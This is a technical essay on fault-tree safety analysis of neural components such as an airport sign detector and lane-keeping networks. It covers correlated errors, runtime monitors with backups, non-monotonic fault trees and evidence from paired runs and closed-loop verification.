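The top event is a malfunction of the alert, which is missing when the crew needs it or present when they don't. Its causes are a malfunction of the warning system's display, a malfunction of the learned component and other random hardware failures. Any one of these is enough to cause the top event, so the tree is monotonic. Following aviation practice, Pai leaves out logic errors in the conventional software.

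Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a malfunction of the alert as minor and allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The share of this for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the allowance per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or in effect one missed sign in 5,000.

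The network has 12 images in which to find the sign. This number comes from a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. At top speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves only 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection.

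The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. This is a voting gate like those in ordinary fault trees. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm the sign is

P(no confirmation) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting this equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds down to a requirement of at most 0.1, at which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses every tenth image could be part of a component that misses only one sign in 20,000.

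Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution instead and arrived at 5 confirming images and a miss probability of up to 0.19. Failure now requires 8 misses, and with these values the formula above gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance.

Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for the 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. This requirement is hard to use because three misses exceed it, and a network that misses each image independently with probability 0.1 would miss three or more for about 11 per cent of signs. The component would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

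Pai calculates that with 26,393 independent test samples, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than 0.012. Twelve images of one sign are not 12 independent samples, so the test would need roughly one separate approach to a sign for each sample.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

Pai admits that the misses are not independent. The 12 images come from one camera filming one scene, and the network responds to similar images in similar ways. In the extreme case, it misses the sign in all 12 images or in none. A network with p = 0.1 then still meets the per-image requirement, but the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate. To stay within that rate, p would have to be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

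Much weaker dependence can still push the component over its allowance. At airport 1, the invented detector misses only 2.3 per cent of the images, well below Pai's limit. If misses were independent, the formula would give a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ that the component fails to confirm a sign. But if the sun is low in one of a sign's 12 images, it is low in all of them. Suppose that misses are independent given the weather. In low sun, the detector then misses at least 7 of the 12 images for 39 per cent of the signs. One sign in a hundred is seen in low sun, so the overall probability is about 3.9 × 10⁻³. That is 19 times the allowance and more than a million times the figure for independent misses. At airport 2, the component fails to confirm one sign in 26, even though the network still meets the requirement per image.

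Pai defends the independence assumption by arguing that it is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic, correlated data. This is a reasonable defence of the requirement on the whole component, because a test on real image sequences would reveal the problem with low sun. It does not justify the requirement per image, because the invented detector meets that requirement and still misses far too many signs. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements derived from them describe the tolerable worst case. The invented detector is a counterexample, since its errors cluster and it does worse than a random detector with the same error rate.

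It is better to analyze each condition separately. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, considers a car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position in several images in a row and so turns left at the wrong moment. If rain or snow causes the errors, an analyst can treat them as independent given the weather. If the oncoming car's reflective surface causes them, they persist, because the same surface is in every image. The analyst can therefore calculate the probability of a harmful run of errors for each condition, as with the low sun, then weight each result by how often the condition occurs and add them up.

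The length of a run of errors can matter more than the average error rate. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracking software loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1, the probability of 14 in a row is 10⁻¹⁴, but one persistent cause can produce all 14. The simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support this. When a car followed another vehicle, more frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

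Software can also introduce dependence by counting the same answer more than once. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes an aerial camera system that adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold. On one flight, its recognition model gave 12 answers, but the software added evidence 1,443 times, about 120 times per answer, because it kept reusing the latest one. A rule that requires six detections offers little protection if all six come from one answer.

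Low sun may also dazzle the pilot, who is the main protection against entering a restricted area. Suppose that the pilot overlooks one sign in 20 in low sun and one in 1,000 in other conditions. Multiplying the overall miss probabilities of the pilot and the component at airport 1 gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ that both miss a sign. Multiplying them separately for each condition and then combining the results gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, more than 30 times as high. An AND gate between a person and a network therefore needs to account for shared causes of failure, just as one between two relays needs to account for a shared power supply.

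### Silent, wrong, late, or correct and unsafe

A learned component can contribute to an accident in several ways, and they differ in what the rest of the system can notice:

| Output | Example in the braking system | What the braking controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | The processor stops | No data, which a simple timer can detect |
| Wrong value | The network misses a sign | "No sign", exactly as on an empty taxiway |
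| Late value | The sixth detection comes after the aircraft has passed its last safe braking point | A correct confirmation, too late to stop |
| Correct value, wrong requirement | Workers have closed a taxiway but put up no sign | "No sign", which is true |

Pai's main correction to the original fault tree distinguishes silence from a missed detection, which are easily confused. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but an alert can be missing while every part of the system is running. A fallback that reacts only to silence would do nothing in that case.

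A wrong value that comes from a coding error rather than from training also counts as a failure of the learned component, even if the network itself is faultless. Khlaaf mentions a case in which a coding error produced "not a number", the marker that computers use for an undefined result, and caused uncontrolled acceleration.

Whether a value is late depends on the deadline, so the basic event has to include one. Pai's 12 images set an implicit deadline, since a sign confirmed after the last image counts as missed. In the aerial camera system, halving the detector's rate means the same evidence takes about twice as long to reach the threshold. An engineer who slows a detector to save power may therefore make timely answers late without changing the network or its error rate per image.

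*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) separates failed, delayed and timely detection in a model of automated driving. In some of its experiments, the accident rate is 0.001 if perception fails and 10⁻⁶ if detection is correct and on time. The paper concludes that the driving policy, which decides how the car acts on what it detects, dominates overall safety because perception rarely fails. That conclusion depends on the assumed numbers, because at these two rates perception failures account for more accidents than correct, timely detections do once perception fails in more than about one in a thousand cases.

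Pai's formula does not count a correct value that leads to an accident as a failure. It compares the network's answer with the required one, so if the requirement is wrong, the failure probability can be zero while the system is still dangerous. In Khlaaf's example from automated driving, a car that has to move into the appropriate lane before a turn can do so by cutting in front of someone who then has to brake hard. Preventing this takes a separate safety requirement, such as not crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. Salako and Muhammad explain that the standards for road vehicles make a similar distinction, with ISO 26262 covering malfunctions and ISO 21448 covering functions that are inadequate even though no part is faulty.

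### Accidents in which nothing fails

Such cases underlie a broader objection to fault trees. Suppose an aircraft is crossing an active runway when the network detects a "No Entry" sign on the far side. The sign is real, the alert is prompt and the crew brakes as trained, so the aircraft stops on the runway in the path of another aircraft. Every component has done what its specification requires, and no event in Pai's tree has occurred.

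System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control rather than failure. Analysts draw a system's human and automatic controllers, the commands each gives and the information each receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For example, commanding an aircraft to brake can be dangerous while it is on an active runway, and analysts can identify this danger without assuming that anything has broken.

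Khlaaf argues that fault trees and related hardware methods do not suit AI-based systems. These methods assume random failures, whereas software fails systematically, and measuring a failure rate does not reveal the design errors behind the failures. Khlaaf adds that methods centred on individual parts miss harm that emerges from the whole system, and that a system can cause harm by meeting its specification. Software developers therefore need a hazard analysis of the whole system, as well as techniques such as STPA or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe).

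The argument from systematic failures is weaker than it seems. A network's wrong answers are systematic, but the inputs that trigger them arrive with certain frequencies, so the failure has a probability in the sense of Pai's formula. Khlaaf's claim that it is technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures is too strong for a fixed sign detector in a stable environment. It is more convincing for the general-purpose models that Khlaaf mainly has in mind, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Khlaaf is right that the probability does not explain the errors, since an engineer could know that p is 0.1 without knowing that the sun is responsible.

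The criticism that these methods look only at parts also applies more to some than to others. Khlaaf's detailed criticism concerns failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from each part and traces the effects of its failure. A fault tree starts from the accident, so analysts can include any cause they think of.

Pai's tree illustrates this reply. One of its basic events is insufficient performance of the learned component, with no broken part behind it. Pai acknowledges that this departs from aviation's recommended practice, which allows only hardware failures as basic events. However, fault tree mathematics accepts any event that has a probability. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues similarly find that safety assessments at several levels can pinpoint failure conditions inherent to machine learning. Their test case is a system that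 helps an aircraft align itself with the runway.

An analyst can even represent the accident on the active runway in a fault tree, as the combination of "aircraft on active runway", "sign ahead" and "component confirms the sign". The last is a working state, so this tree, unlike Pai's, is non-monotonic.

Modelling "insufficient performance" as a basic event still leaves out a good deal. A basic event has no internal structure, so it gives a designer a probability to reduce but doesn't show how to reduce it. It also either occurs or does not, while a detector's errors vary in size. A position estimate that is 10 centimetres off and one that is 10 metres off count as the same event unless the analyst sets a limit between them. The tree also omits dependence on shared conditions unless the analyst adds events such as "low sun".

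The greatest gap is the cause nobody has thought of. An analyst who realises that braking on an active runway is dangerous can easily add it to the tree, but the rules for drawing the tree don't prompt the idea. STPA prompts it by having analysts go through every command, though they can also overlook a situation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that some safety problems become apparent only when a system operates in the real world. A performance event covers such a problem only if the network's answer was wrong by the standard the engineers had already written down.

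## Can a learned component make a system safer by failing, and does it then need a non-monotonic fault tree?

If the detector misses a "No Entry" sign on the far side of an active runway, the crew does not stop in the path of another aircraft. A learned component can make a system safer by failing in at least four situations:

- The component goes silent and a safer backup takes over.
- Its error cancels an error in another part.
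- Its specification is unsafe and it fails to do what the specification requires.
- A later part has adapted to its errors, so correcting them makes the whole system worse.

The evidence for these is uneven, and some of them need no NOT gate at all.

### An outage that brings in a backup

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the output of a learned component and hands control to a simpler backup when the output looks unsafe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Sha's Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverifiable controller with a simple, verifiable one. In a version for cars, the safety layer finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. Within its stated limits, the algorithm detects every obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If the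 learned layer misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car.

Now suppose a simple timer also hands control to the backup whenever the learned component stops producing output. A wrong output is then more dangerous than no output, because it can get past the monitor. If the component crashes during a run of wrong outputs, the crash may prevent an accident.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a neural network is safe, though useless, under a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning. The backup then handles every input, so the system is only as safe as its backup.

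Removing a learned component has helped in at least one documented case. *QUIVER* (2026) measures how disturbances spread through chains of AI models. In one commercial system, the reranker, a stage that reorders candidate results, was about twice as noisy as the next noisiest stage. When the team removed it, the quality of the final output improved. The case is weak evidence about vehicles, because the system was not safety-critical and removing a component permanently is different from having it fail in service.

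### What fault injection can reveal

Engineers can look for helpful failures by deliberately corrupting data or memory and watching what the system does, a method called fault injection. Most results show harm or no effect. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to write such tests for automated driving. It flips one, three or five bits in the perception, planning or control software and records how often the car completes its mission. Faults in control do the most damage because they act directly on the vehicle, and faults in perception generally do the least.

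A success rate can hide cases where a fault prevents a collision. Suppose 10 of 100 simulated drives end in a collision without the fault and 15 with it. The fault may have caused five collisions and prevented none, or caused 12 and prevented seven. The average gives only the difference between failure criticality and repair criticality. To measure each one, a tester has to run every drive with and without the fault under otherwise identical conditions and count the changes in both directions.

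The usual labels also hide improvements. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) compares each corrupted network with the fault-free one and calls a fault "masked" if the output is unchanged, "safe" if only the confidence changes, and "critical" if the predicted category changes. A fault that corrects a wrong prediction therefore counts as critical. The study also measures the relative loss of accuracy, which would be negative if a fault improved the network overall, but this is again an average.

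*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that none of its randomly injected faults led to a hazardous driving situation, although the car came closer to other road users when there were several faults. In one run, the faults made the car speed up, and later braking made up for it. This is ordinary fault tolerance, in which working parts undo an error. It gives no reason for a NOT gate, because the recovery did not come from two errors cancelling each other.

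Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, do report improved outcomes. They trained software to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into traps, and flipped bits during training. In a few cases, the resulting software reached the goal more often than software trained without faults. Wan and colleagues suspect that the disturbance made the software explore more. But these faults during training produced a different component, and a fault tree describes failures of the component in service.

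A more relevant measure comes from Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*. Their neural controller helps to keep a spacecraft pointing in the right direction when its reaction wheels lose power. For each layer of the network, they define an effect:

effect = average tracking error with small random changes to the layer's weights − average tracking error without them

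A negative value means that the changes reduce the error. Taheri and colleagues calculate the effect for faults and disturbances that were not included in the network's training, and use it to choose which layer to adjust in flight. If damage to a layer reduces the error only while a wheel is also faulty, the two faults partly cancel. The definition allows for this but does not show how often it happens.

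### Errors that cancel

A lane-keeping system makes the logic clear. Suppose that a neural network places the centre of the lane half a metre too far to the left (A), and that the steering software has an offset of half a metre to the right (C). Either error alone takes the car out of its lane. Together they leave it in the middle, so

φ = (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ C)

This is the same function as for the cooling loop with reversed connections, and both events are biform. But learned components can acquire matching errors through training, without anyone reversing a connection.

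Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, illustrate this with two models that pass their answers to a third. The third model gives perfect answers by using the anti-correlation between the first two models' errors. When a better version replaces one of the first two, the third gets worse, even after retraining. Wu and colleagues describe the better version as free of errors, so the example makes sense only if its task differs from the third model's. Otherwise, the third model could copy its answers. The example proves that improving one model can make another worse, but Wu and colleagues did not find cancelling errors in their experiment with real images.

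### Doing what an unsafe specification requires

For the runway, let F mean that the learned component fails to confirm a sign. Let E mean that the sign guards an area that the aircraft is about to enter by mistake, and R that the sign is on the far side of an active runway that the aircraft is crossing. If the crew relies on the alert,

φ = (E ∧ F) ∨ (R ∧ ¬F)

F is biform. A sign cannot be in both positions at once, so if failures to confirm are independent of the sign's position, the probability of an accident is P(E) q_F + P(R) (1 − q_F). A better detector makes the system safer as long as E is more common than R, which is likely at most airports.

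Zeller extends component fault trees to component fault and deficiency trees, which also cover weaknesses of the intended function. Adding a deficiency does not by itself make a tree non-monotonic. For example, a network's inability to recognise signs in snow behaves like any other cause of a missed sign. NOT logic is necessary only if the deficiency causes harm when the component works and a failure of the component would prevent that harm.

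The best response here is usually to change the specification. If the system withholds the alert while the aircraft is on an active runway, R ∧ ¬F disappears and the tree is monotonic again.

### Parts that have adapted to each other's errors

Wu and colleagues call an improvement self-defeating if it makes one model better at its own task but a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model. Their experiment uses a system like those in self-driving cars. A network compares the images from two cameras and estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the images. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can calculate distances and build a three-dimensional picture, in which separate networks detect cars and pedestrians.

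The original disparity network had an average error of 1.28. Wu and colleagues trained a second version to minimise the disparity error directly, which reduced it to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors. The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, for which higher is better:

| Detector | Original disparity | Improved disparity | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
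| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The largest drop was almost seven points, for pedestrians. Wu and colleagues do not mention this drop in their discussion, where they describe the pedestrian result as unchanged in three dimensions.

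The explanation weakens the case for a NOT gate. The update reduced the network's error within 20 metres from 1.32 to about 1.2, but raised it at longer distances from about 1.1 to about 1.2. Most cars are far away, so the car detectors received worse information about most of their targets. An analyst could represent this with two ordinary basic events, "wrong disparity nearby" and "wrong disparity far away". The update made the first less probable and the second more probable, and a monotonic tree can show the hazard rising as a result.

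The pedestrian result is more surprising, because Wu and colleagues tested only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. They suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians had harmed the detectors' training. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved disparities raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20 for one detector and from 44.10 to 46.14 for the other. True disparities gave by far the best results in every row of the table, so the results don't suggest that the detectors needed the errors.

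A more basic reason this experiment does not call for a non-monotonic tree is that a structure function describes one system whose parts fail and recover. Retraining a detector creates a new system with its own structure function and probabilities, so the right response to a self-defeating improvement is to redo the analysis after the update.

An update without retraining is closer to what the fault tree models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects that reuse trained models, warns that minor changes in an earlier model's output can silently break later parts. Suppose that in the lane-keeping system, A and C each occur 10 per cent of the time and occur together 9 per cent of the time, because the steering software was tuned to the network's usual behaviour. The car then leaves its lane 2 per cent of the time, when only one of them occurs. If engineers correct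 the network but leave the steering software alone, A no longer occurs to cancel C, and the car leaves its lane 10 per cent of the time.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, report a similar effect in customer-service agents built from language models. Each agent has four modules in sequence: one rewrites the customer's request, one plans, a router chooses the next tool, and the last writes the reply. The router was responsible for the most failures. When Yoon and Kim added five corrected examples to the router's instructions, an index of failure rose by 0.243 and 0.683 for two of the underlying models and hardly changed for the third. Patching the first module in the same way lowered the index for all three, though these improvements were not statistically significant on their own.

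One of Yoon and Kim's results counts against their suggestion that later modules adapt to the typical errors of earlier ones, so that a correction disturbs them. When they replaced the router's choice with the correct one, the index fell by 2.007 for one model and 1.795 for another, by far the largest improvements for those models. Part of the fall is automatic because the index includes the router's own errors, but correct choices should still have hurt the last module if it depended on wrong ones. The experiment is better evidence that a repair can go wrong than that a working router does harm.

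### A worked example with a monitor and a backup

Runtime assurance is the most useful case to calculate, because designers build it on purpose. Take a neural controller with a monitor and a backup, and let

- W mean that the network answers the current input wrongly, or would if it were running
- S mean that the network is silent because of an outage
- M mean that the monitor lets a wrong output through
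- B mean that the backup fails when it has to take over.

A hazard arises if a wrong output gets past the monitor, or if the backup has to take over and fails:

φ = (W ∧ M ∧ ¬S) ∨ ((S ∨ (W ∧ ¬M)) ∧ B)

Multiplying this out gives {W, M, ¬S}, {S, B} and {W, ¬M, B}. Applying the consensus rule to the first two products gives {W, M, B}. Applying it again to {W, M, B} and {W, ¬M, B} gives {W, B}, which replaces both. The prime implicants are

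{W, M, ¬S}, {S, B} and {W, B}.

If the network's answer is wrong and the backup has failed, the system fails whether the monitor misses the error or hands control to the backup. M no longer appears negated, and S is the only biform event.

If the four events are independent, the exact probability is

Q = (1 − q_S) q_W (q_M + (1 − q_M) q_B) + q_S q_B

The coherent approximation deletes ¬S, which leaves (W ∧ M) ∨ (S ∧ B) ∨ (W ∧ B) with the probability

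Q⁺ = q_W (q_M + (1 − q_M) q_B) + (1 − q_W) q_S q_B

With q_W = 0.01, q_M = 0.1 and q_B = 0.0001, the results are:

| Probability of an outage | Exact | Coherent approximation | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001000 | 0.001001 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.00073 | 0.00103 | 41% |

The approximation is accurate enough for a network that is rarely silent. An outage probability of 0.3 is plausible for a network that switches itself off in heavy rain or darkness, though it would be implausibly high for an ordinary computer. But it is then doubtful that S and W are independent, because the network is silent just when it would make the most mistakes, and outages prevent more accidents than the formula implies.

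The approximation can also make a change that increases risk look like an improvement. Suppose engineers reduce the outage probability from 0.3 to 0.001. The true probability of a hazard rises by 37 per cent, from 0.00073 to 0.00100, because the network runs more of the time and can make more errors. Under the approximation, it falls slightly, from 0.00103 to 0.00100. Outages reduce the risk if the backup fails less than about once in 1,000 times, and increase it if the backup fails more often.

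An analyst who knows nothing about the network cannot find the worst case by setting both of its failures to 1. With W = 1 and S = 1, the exact function reduces to B, with probability 0.0001. With W = 1 and S = 0, it reduces to M ∨ B, with probability about 0.1, so setting both failures to 1 would understate the worst case by a factor of about 1,000.

### Does the monitor fail when the network does?

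The example has so far assumed that W and M are independent, which is its weakest assumption. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it monitors, so a dazzled camera can mislead both. A monitor that relies on the network's own confidence is especially vulnerable. According to *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), a model trained on clear daytime images may misclassify foggy or night scenes with the same high confidence. The paper proposes a monitor, about 5 per cent of the network's size, that checks the network's inner layers instead. Such a monitor may detect more errors, but it still depends on the same image.

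Suppose that 1 per cent of images have a low sun. In those images, the network is wrong half the time and the monitor misses 80 per cent of errors. In all other images, the network is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time and the monitor misses 9.3 per cent of errors. Averaged over all images, the network's error rate is still about 0.01 and the monitor's miss rate about 0.1. But the probability that W and M occur together rises from 0.001 to about 0.0045, even if they are independent given the light. If the monitor missed every error, the probability would be 0.01.

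M matters only when W has occurred, so the right value for q_M is the probability that the monitor misses an error, given that there is one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives a bound of this kind:

P(missed | perception has failed) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is a tolerance the designer chooses, n is the number of examples used to calibrate the monitor, and TV is the distance between the distributions of failures in use and during calibration. With δ = 0.1 and 99 examples, the bound is 0.11 plus TV. More examples reduce the middle term, but they don't help with kinds of failure that the calibration did not include.

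Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that training the controller further could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the controller's own behaviour safer. For example, if training reduces the controller's error rate from 0.01 to 0.006 but the monitor now misses 20 per cent of errors instead of 10, the rate of missed errors rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012.

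The tree does not need another NOT gate to represent this, even though it looks like non-monotonic behaviour. If training had only removed old errors and the car met the same situations as before, the number of missed errors could not have risen. The new controller must therefore make some errors that the old one did not, or drive into different situations. Either way, P(M | W) has changed, and the analyst has to measure it again after each update.

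Using different kinds of monitors together can reduce the dependence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three on a system that uses a camera to land aircraft. Their combined safety gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they mostly caught different errors. Combining them also reduced availability, because each monitor rejects some acceptable outputs.

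These false alarms can do harm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's safety gain as the safety of the monitored system minus that of the network alone, and the gain can be negative. Suppose the network is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the backup fails one time in ten, and the monitor raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of correct outputs. Adding the monitor then more than doubles the probability of a hazard, from 0.01 to 0.0217, of which 0.0019 comes from undetected errors and failed handovers after real errors, and 0.0198 from failed handovers after false alarms.

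### One component with three states

The NOT gate in the worked example comes from describing one network by two separate failures. In reality, the network's output is correct, silent or wrong, and an outage overrides a wrong answer. An analyst can model this directly:

| State of the network | Condition for a hazard | Probability of a hazard in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 0 |
| Silent | B | 0.0001 |
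| Wrong | M ∨ B | 0.10009 |

Each condition includes the one above it. Moving down the table can bring on a hazard but never remove one, so the tree is monotonic in the order correct, silent, wrong. To draw it with ordinary gates, let D mean that the output is silent or wrong, and E that it is wrong:

φ = (D ∧ B) ∨ (E ∧ M)

The minimal cut sets are {D, B} and {E, M}. With an outage probability of 0.3, D has a probability of 0.307 and E has 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. The probabilities of the two cut sets add up to 0.000731, which agrees with the exact result to three figures. This tree is simpler than the coherent approximation and avoids its 41 per cent error. D and E are not independent, since a wrong output counts as both, so the software has to allow for that when calculating an exact value.

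The worst-case argument also holds again, so an analyst who knows nothing about the network can set it to "wrong", and the result covers the other two states.

A more available network can still be more dangerous after recoding, but the recoding explains why. If the outage probability falls by 0.1, the probability of a correct output rises by 0.099 and that of a wrong output by 0.001. Using the backup less lowers the hazard probability by 0.00001, while the additional wrong outputs raise it by 0.0001. If the other parts behave as before, a change to the network is certain not to increase the hazard only if it raises neither the probability of D nor that of E. Restarting a silent network while the sun is still low and the monitor still blind moves it from "silent" to "wrong" and may cause the accident.

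Recoding as ordered states works only if one ordering holds in every situation. Write φ_s(y) for the top event when the component is in state s and all other parts are in state y. The order correct, silent, wrong is valid if

φ_correct(y) ≤ φ_silent(y) ≤ φ_wrong(y) for every y.

For other machines, such as brakes, "silent" may come last, which is acceptable as long as it comes last every time.

Cancelling errors fail the test because neither state of the component is always better. In the lane-keeping system, a correct estimate leads to a hazard if C has occurred, and a wrong estimate leads to one if C has not. The airport detector fails the test for the same reason, but the analyst can use one tree for signs that guard restricted areas and another for signs beyond an active runway. Each tree is monotonic with its own ordering of the detector's states. This works because the detector does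 not influence where the sign is.

For some components, the correct state is always best, but which of two failures is worse depends on the state of the rest of the system. A monitor that never raises an alarm is dangerous when the network is wrong, while one that always raises an alarm is dangerous when the backup is broken. An analyst can still build a tree without NOT gates by treating the two failures as mutually exclusive basic events. A worst-case analysis then has to try both failures. The sum of the cut-set probabilities is a safe bound, but the product bound may not be.

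### Is the coherent approximation good enough?

No published non-monotonic fault tree of a neural controller seems to exist. The nearest published models avoid the problem. Bansal and colleagues represent a car's software as a network of functions, each of which is either faulty or not. A fault in the learned obstacle detector causes harm only if the safety layer's detector is also faulty. The model is monotonic and does not distinguish silence from a wrong output. Its safety proof assumes that the safety layer always has a safe action available. In the worked example, this means that B never occurs. Jahanian considers non-monotonic trees less common than monotonic ones but sometimes inevitable. The lack of examples may mean that analysts of neural controllers have not needed NOT gates, or only that their tools and handbooks discourage using them.

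The coherent approximation never understates the probability of the top event, standard software can process it, and reviewers can read it. At an outage probability of 0.001 its error is 0.1 per cent, while dependence between the network and the monitor can change the answer by a factor of ten. An engineer with limited time should therefore measure P(M | W) before accounting for ¬S.

Its weakness is in guiding decisions, as with the isolation valve on the gas line. It gets the effect of fewer outages backwards and doesn't show the risk from restarts. Anyone using the tree to choose between a more available network, a better monitor and a better backup needs to know whether each change raises or lowers the risk. For runtime assurance, the ordered states show this with almost no extra work, and they are the better choice whenever the ordering test succeeds.

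Full non-monotonic analysis is worth the effort mainly for cancelling errors, where recoding fails and the approximation can be far off. When the errors in the lane-keeping system are tuned to each other as before, the approximation A ∨ C gives a hazard probability of 0.11, but the true value is 0.02. Under the approximation, correcting the network alone would reduce the hazard's probability slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10, but in fact it would make the hazard five times as probable.

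## What evidence can support the fault tree of a system with a neural controller?

In the lane-keeping example, the analyst already knew that the two errors cancel and how often each one occurs. In a real project, the analyst needs evidence for both the tree's logic and its probabilities. A few well-chosen runs may settle a question about the logic, but confirming a very small failure probability can take more hours of operation than any fleet will log.

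### Paired runs

A tester who runs each situation twice, once with a failure and once without, can count separately how often the failure causes the hazard and how often it prevents it. The two runs must otherwise be identical, including the random numbers that generate the sensor noise.

A system of n components has 2ⁿ joint states, and n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of states differ in exactly one component. With ten components, 1,024 runs per situation are enough to compare all 5,120 pairs. With 30 components, a complete test needs more than a billion runs per situation, but 466 runs cover every state with at most two failures.

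The neural controller with a monitor and a backup has four basic events, so 16 runs cover all 32 comparisons between runs that differ in one event. Eight of these compare runs with and without a network outage. The outage makes no difference in five of them and causes the hazard in two, where the backup is broken and the network's answer is correct. In the remaining comparison, a wrong output has passed the monitor and the backup works, so the outage removes the hazard, which proves that the tree is non-monotonic.

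The tester should force these failures rather than wait for them. With the probabilities used earlier, the revealing combination occurs by chance in about one run in 1,000, so a set of 1,000 random runs would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

In a large system, the tester can check only a sample of the comparisons. A single reversal in the sample disproves monotonicity, but no sample can prove it. If one comparison in 1,000 were a reversal, a tester who made 3,000 random comparisons would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding no reversals.

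A learned component can also fail in many ways. For example, a lane estimate can be half a metre off to the left or to the right. Only one of these errors cancels a given steering offset, so the tester has to try both.

Chance can produce reversals too. A detector's failure might delay a car by two seconds, so that it misses a cyclist it would have hit, but the same delay could just as easily have caused a collision. The tester should repeat such a pair with slightly different timings. If the failure prevents collisions only by luck and does not lower the overall collision rate, the analyst can account for timing in the tree's probabilities. If it prevents them consistently in a recognisable situation, such as low sun, the analyst should include that situation in the tree.

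### Bounding every trajectory at once

Closed-loop verification bounds all the trajectories from a set of starting states as the controller and the physical system (the plant) act on each other, whereas a simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, contrast closed-loop verification with static verification, which checks a network's outputs for a set of inputs and ignores the plant.

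Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, apply a closed-loop method to a spacecraft that has to meet a target in orbit. Their network has five hidden layers of 32 neurons. It reads the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane and outputs the direction of thrust. The analysis has four steps:

1. Insert the network's formula into the equations of motion, so that the starting state alone determines the trajectory.
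2. Approximate the spacecraft's closest approach to the target as a polynomial in the starting position.
3. Split any region of starting positions in which the polynomial is too inaccurate. The polynomials are of fourth order, so halving a region divides the bound on the error by 32.
4. Bound the polynomial over each region with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, add a margin for the polynomial's error, and compare the result with the limit.

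The starting positions fill a rectangle of 110 by 300 metres. A single score combines the errors in position and velocity, and its limit is 1. A position error of 5 metres together with a velocity error of 0.01 metres per second just meets the limit, as does a position error of about 7 metres if the velocity is exactly right. The method divided the rectangle into 35 regions, and 30 of them, covering 92.2 per cent of the area, met the limit. The highest score that the bounds allow anywhere is 2.33.

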